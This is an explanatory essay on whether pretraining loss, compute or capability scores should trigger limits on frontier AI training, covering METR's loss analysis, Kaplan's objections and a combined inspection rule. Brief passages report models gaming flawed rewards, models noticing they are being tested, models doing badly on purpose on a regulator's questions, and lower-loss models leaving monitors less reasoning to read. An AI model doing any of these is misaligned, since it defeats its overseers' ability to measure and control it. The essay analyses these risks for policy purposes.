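### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

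METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

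On OpenAI's scale, a developer 0.022 short of a limit would have taken a year to reach it at the old pace but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which is less time than many training runs take. At the new pace, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to the start of Pachocki's 0.70–0.68 window in about two and a half months.

With fixed methods, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by a smaller absolute amount than the one before, so steady growth in compute should make the line flatten. Something else must have changed. One possibility is that AI systems had begun to speed up pretraining research. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation. gw thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied a backlog of research and spare compute all at once. The break in the trend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's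 president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining seems to have followed five or six months later, long enough for another large run. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the best hypothesis so far.

The acceleration could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI's held-out data is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but mentions that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer packed more code into each token, each token would be harder to predict, and progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. That would exaggerate the acceleration, but it would not explain the steep fall after February, when no tokenizer change is known to have happened.

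Anthropic's figures suggest at least some of the acceleration is real. Based on the losses 机器之心 lists, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025, and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, counting an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic use different test data, so the sizes of their declines can't be compared, but both companies' losses began to fall faster. METR considers Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

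Capability scores did not start improving faster when loss did. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest a possible reason. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The balance between loss and this skill has varied across OpenAI's models over time, and both indices let models use as many tokens as they find useful. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

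This explanation fits a forum post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), which separates the ECI trend by company. The post finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. OpenAI's capabilities therefore accelerated while its loss was flat, and its loss accelerated later without a matching change in capabilities. A regulator could not safely use the recent trend to convert one measure into the other.

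### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and arguing that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. He compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. 机器之心 gives these figures from his article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
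| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses come from different test sets, so they can be compared only within each company. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points in capability. On the scale Epoch AI uses, 22 points is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places, but capability rose 10.5 points across them in eight months.

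A loss limit could even stop the wrong model. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) also reports that a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The same could happen under a halt. If o3 had been the trigger model, a limit at its loss would have stopped any new run like GPT-4.5's. It would not have stopped further reinforcement learning on GPT-4o, from which OpenAI is thought to have made o3, because OpenAI had already reached GPT-4o's loss.

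A regulator could defend stopping GPT-4.5 in that case, because reinforcement learning might have turned it into a model stronger than o3. But the regulator would have to control post-training separately, because the developer of model M in the earlier example could give it a large amount of reinforcement learning without lowering its pretraining loss.

Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how they finish a run, add other training objectives, switch to a different way of generating text, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. The model might be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so they wouldn't pay less for the model.

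In the example, if C's methods were 12.5 times as efficient as T's, its developer would have to raise C's measured loss by only slightly more than 0.022 to finish a model equal to T. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z.

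Auditors would notice that trick, and Larsen and his co-authors think auditors could catch subtler ones by reading the training code and data. Auditors could also train the model briefly to bring out anything the developer had suppressed, then measure its loss again. It may still be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a developer could have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, even if this worsened its score on predicting the next one.

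Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways nobody intended. Anthropic says flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

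He compared four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time, as evidence that stronger pretraining helps. From smallest to largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better. He calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. A comparison of four models from one company cannot show whether the larger models behave better in general or only when tested.

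Pachocki's side counters that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI found this, but thinks the monitoring models would improve too. The dispute matters less for a halt than for voluntary pacing, because the incentive Kaplan describes exists only if reinforcement learning stays unrestricted, and a halt could cap reinforcement learning as well.

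### The AI Futures Project's verdict

Larsen and colleagues examine a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which nobody trains a model with lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI down. They also suspect that post-training alone may already be enough to turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

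Their larger worry is that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit stopped them from using fully. Someone could steal or leak those methods, and progress would jump when the limit ended. In the example, if methods became ten times as efficient during a one-year halt, a run of the same raw size as T could reach a loss of about 1.64 as soon as the halt ended, compared with T's 1.70. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised a similar concern that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

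A raw compute floor has the same problem, so this is a reason to restrict research under either kind of limit, not to prefer a compute floor. Larsen and his co-authors would be much more enthusiastic about loss limits if they came with restrictions on algorithmic progress in pretraining. Even without those restrictions, they think the time gained would probably be worth it, and that companies could amend an imperfect standard as people found ways around it. They point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a company had crossed a limit. Under a halt, a regulator would do that.

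### A capability index as the yardstick

A capability index covers what loss leaves out, because it scores the finished model. To build one, testers estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In a mathematics index that Epoch AI built to be comparable with the ECI, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. This lets testers place models on one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests, and replace old questions as they become too easy.

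A regulator could stop any developer whose best model came within a few points of T. Kaplan thinks an index is harder to cheat on than loss, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and auditors are more likely to notice a lie. But under a halt, developers would gain much more from lying or from training a model to do badly on the regulator's questions.

The main problem is that a model can be scored only after pretraining and at least some post-training, when a model as capable as T may already exist. Public scores come even later. In November 2026, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on AECI, while Fable 5.2, its best public model, scored 179.4. A regulator that tested only public models would have been 6.9 points behind.

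The margin would need to be wide because scores are rising quickly. Anthropic's best score rose by about 3.3 points a month in the five months after June, when Fable 5 scored 169.9. At that pace, a margin of five points would last about six weeks, and a model could gain 13 points between tests four months apart.

Index scores are comparable only if testers run every model with the same settings and token budget. Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with their public ones, so the AECI comparison between the two companies is not quite fair. A general index may also be a poor measure of the ability that set off the halt. A model could match T's score and still be much worse at biology, or score well below T and be just as good at breaking into networks.

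### Combining compute, loss and capability

A halt could use each measure at the stage where it works best. The limits below are examples based on T.

| Stage | Measure | Example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Raw compute and forecast loss | Stop runs of 2.5×10^26 FLOP or more, or with a forecast loss of 1.722 or less; exempt runs below 10^24 FLOP |
| During pretraining | Loss at checkpoints | Stop at 1.722 |
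| During post-training | Capability index and danger tests | Stop within five points of T, or if the danger tests show a similar ability |

The upper compute limit is half of T's total compute, which stops runs that could match T with only slightly better methods. Between 10^24 FLOP and that limit, developers could train models provided inspectors could check their progress. Inspectors should check after fixed amounts of compute instead of fixed shares of a run. If B's methods were 26 times as efficient as T's, inspectors checking after a tenth of the run would find a model slightly ahead of T. If they checked every 2×10^24 FLOP, they would catch it soon after it crossed the limit on loss or capability.

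Tests need to be much closer together during reinforcement learning, since R1-Zero made its large gain with less than 10^23 FLOP. A short automated test every 10^22 FLOP would have measured that gain in several steps. Inspectors could save the slower danger tests for models whose scores were rising towards T's. The developer of M would face about 50 short tests during its planned run.

The next table compares the combined rule with its parts in four cases. The raw floor is one tenth of T's compute and counts only new training.

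| Case | Raw floor alone | Loss limit alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, with T's methods | stops | continues | continues, then faces tests in post-training |
| C, 12.5 times as efficient as T | continues | stops halfway | stops halfway |
| C, equally efficient but with its loss disguised | continues | continues | stops after pretraining, if the tests reveal its ability |
| M, with heavy reinforcement learning | continues | continues | stops partway through, if the tests reveal its ability |

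The combined rule does better than either part alone in the last two cases, but only by relying on capability tests. In the disguised run, a model with T's potential would already exist by the time inspectors found out. The regulator would have to secure or delete it, which is much harder than stopping a run. Auditors who read the training code and test each checkpoint for hidden abilities would therefore be worth having, even though honest developers would find them intrusive.

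Kaplan also wants to combine measures, keeping loss as an early warning while tracking capability scores, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These figures could warn a regulator that methods were about to improve faster, but they would not show whether a particular run should stop.

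Anthropic also plans to host independent evaluators with about as much access as its own risk-assessment teams have. Inspectors would need similar access in order to test checkpoints and unreleased models. They could not get it from a developer training in secret, so compute would still be the only one of the three measures that outsiders could estimate without the developer's help.

The exempt level would still have to fall over time, because nobody would check the loss of runs below it. A run of 10^24 FLOP could match T only with methods 500 times as efficient as T's, which would take about 2.7 years to reach if efficiency grew 10× a year and 1.6 years if it grew 50×. But lowering the exempt level too fast would do less harm than lowering a prohibition too fast. A university group with an ordinary run above the exempt level would have to accept inspections and report its loss, but could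 go on training.
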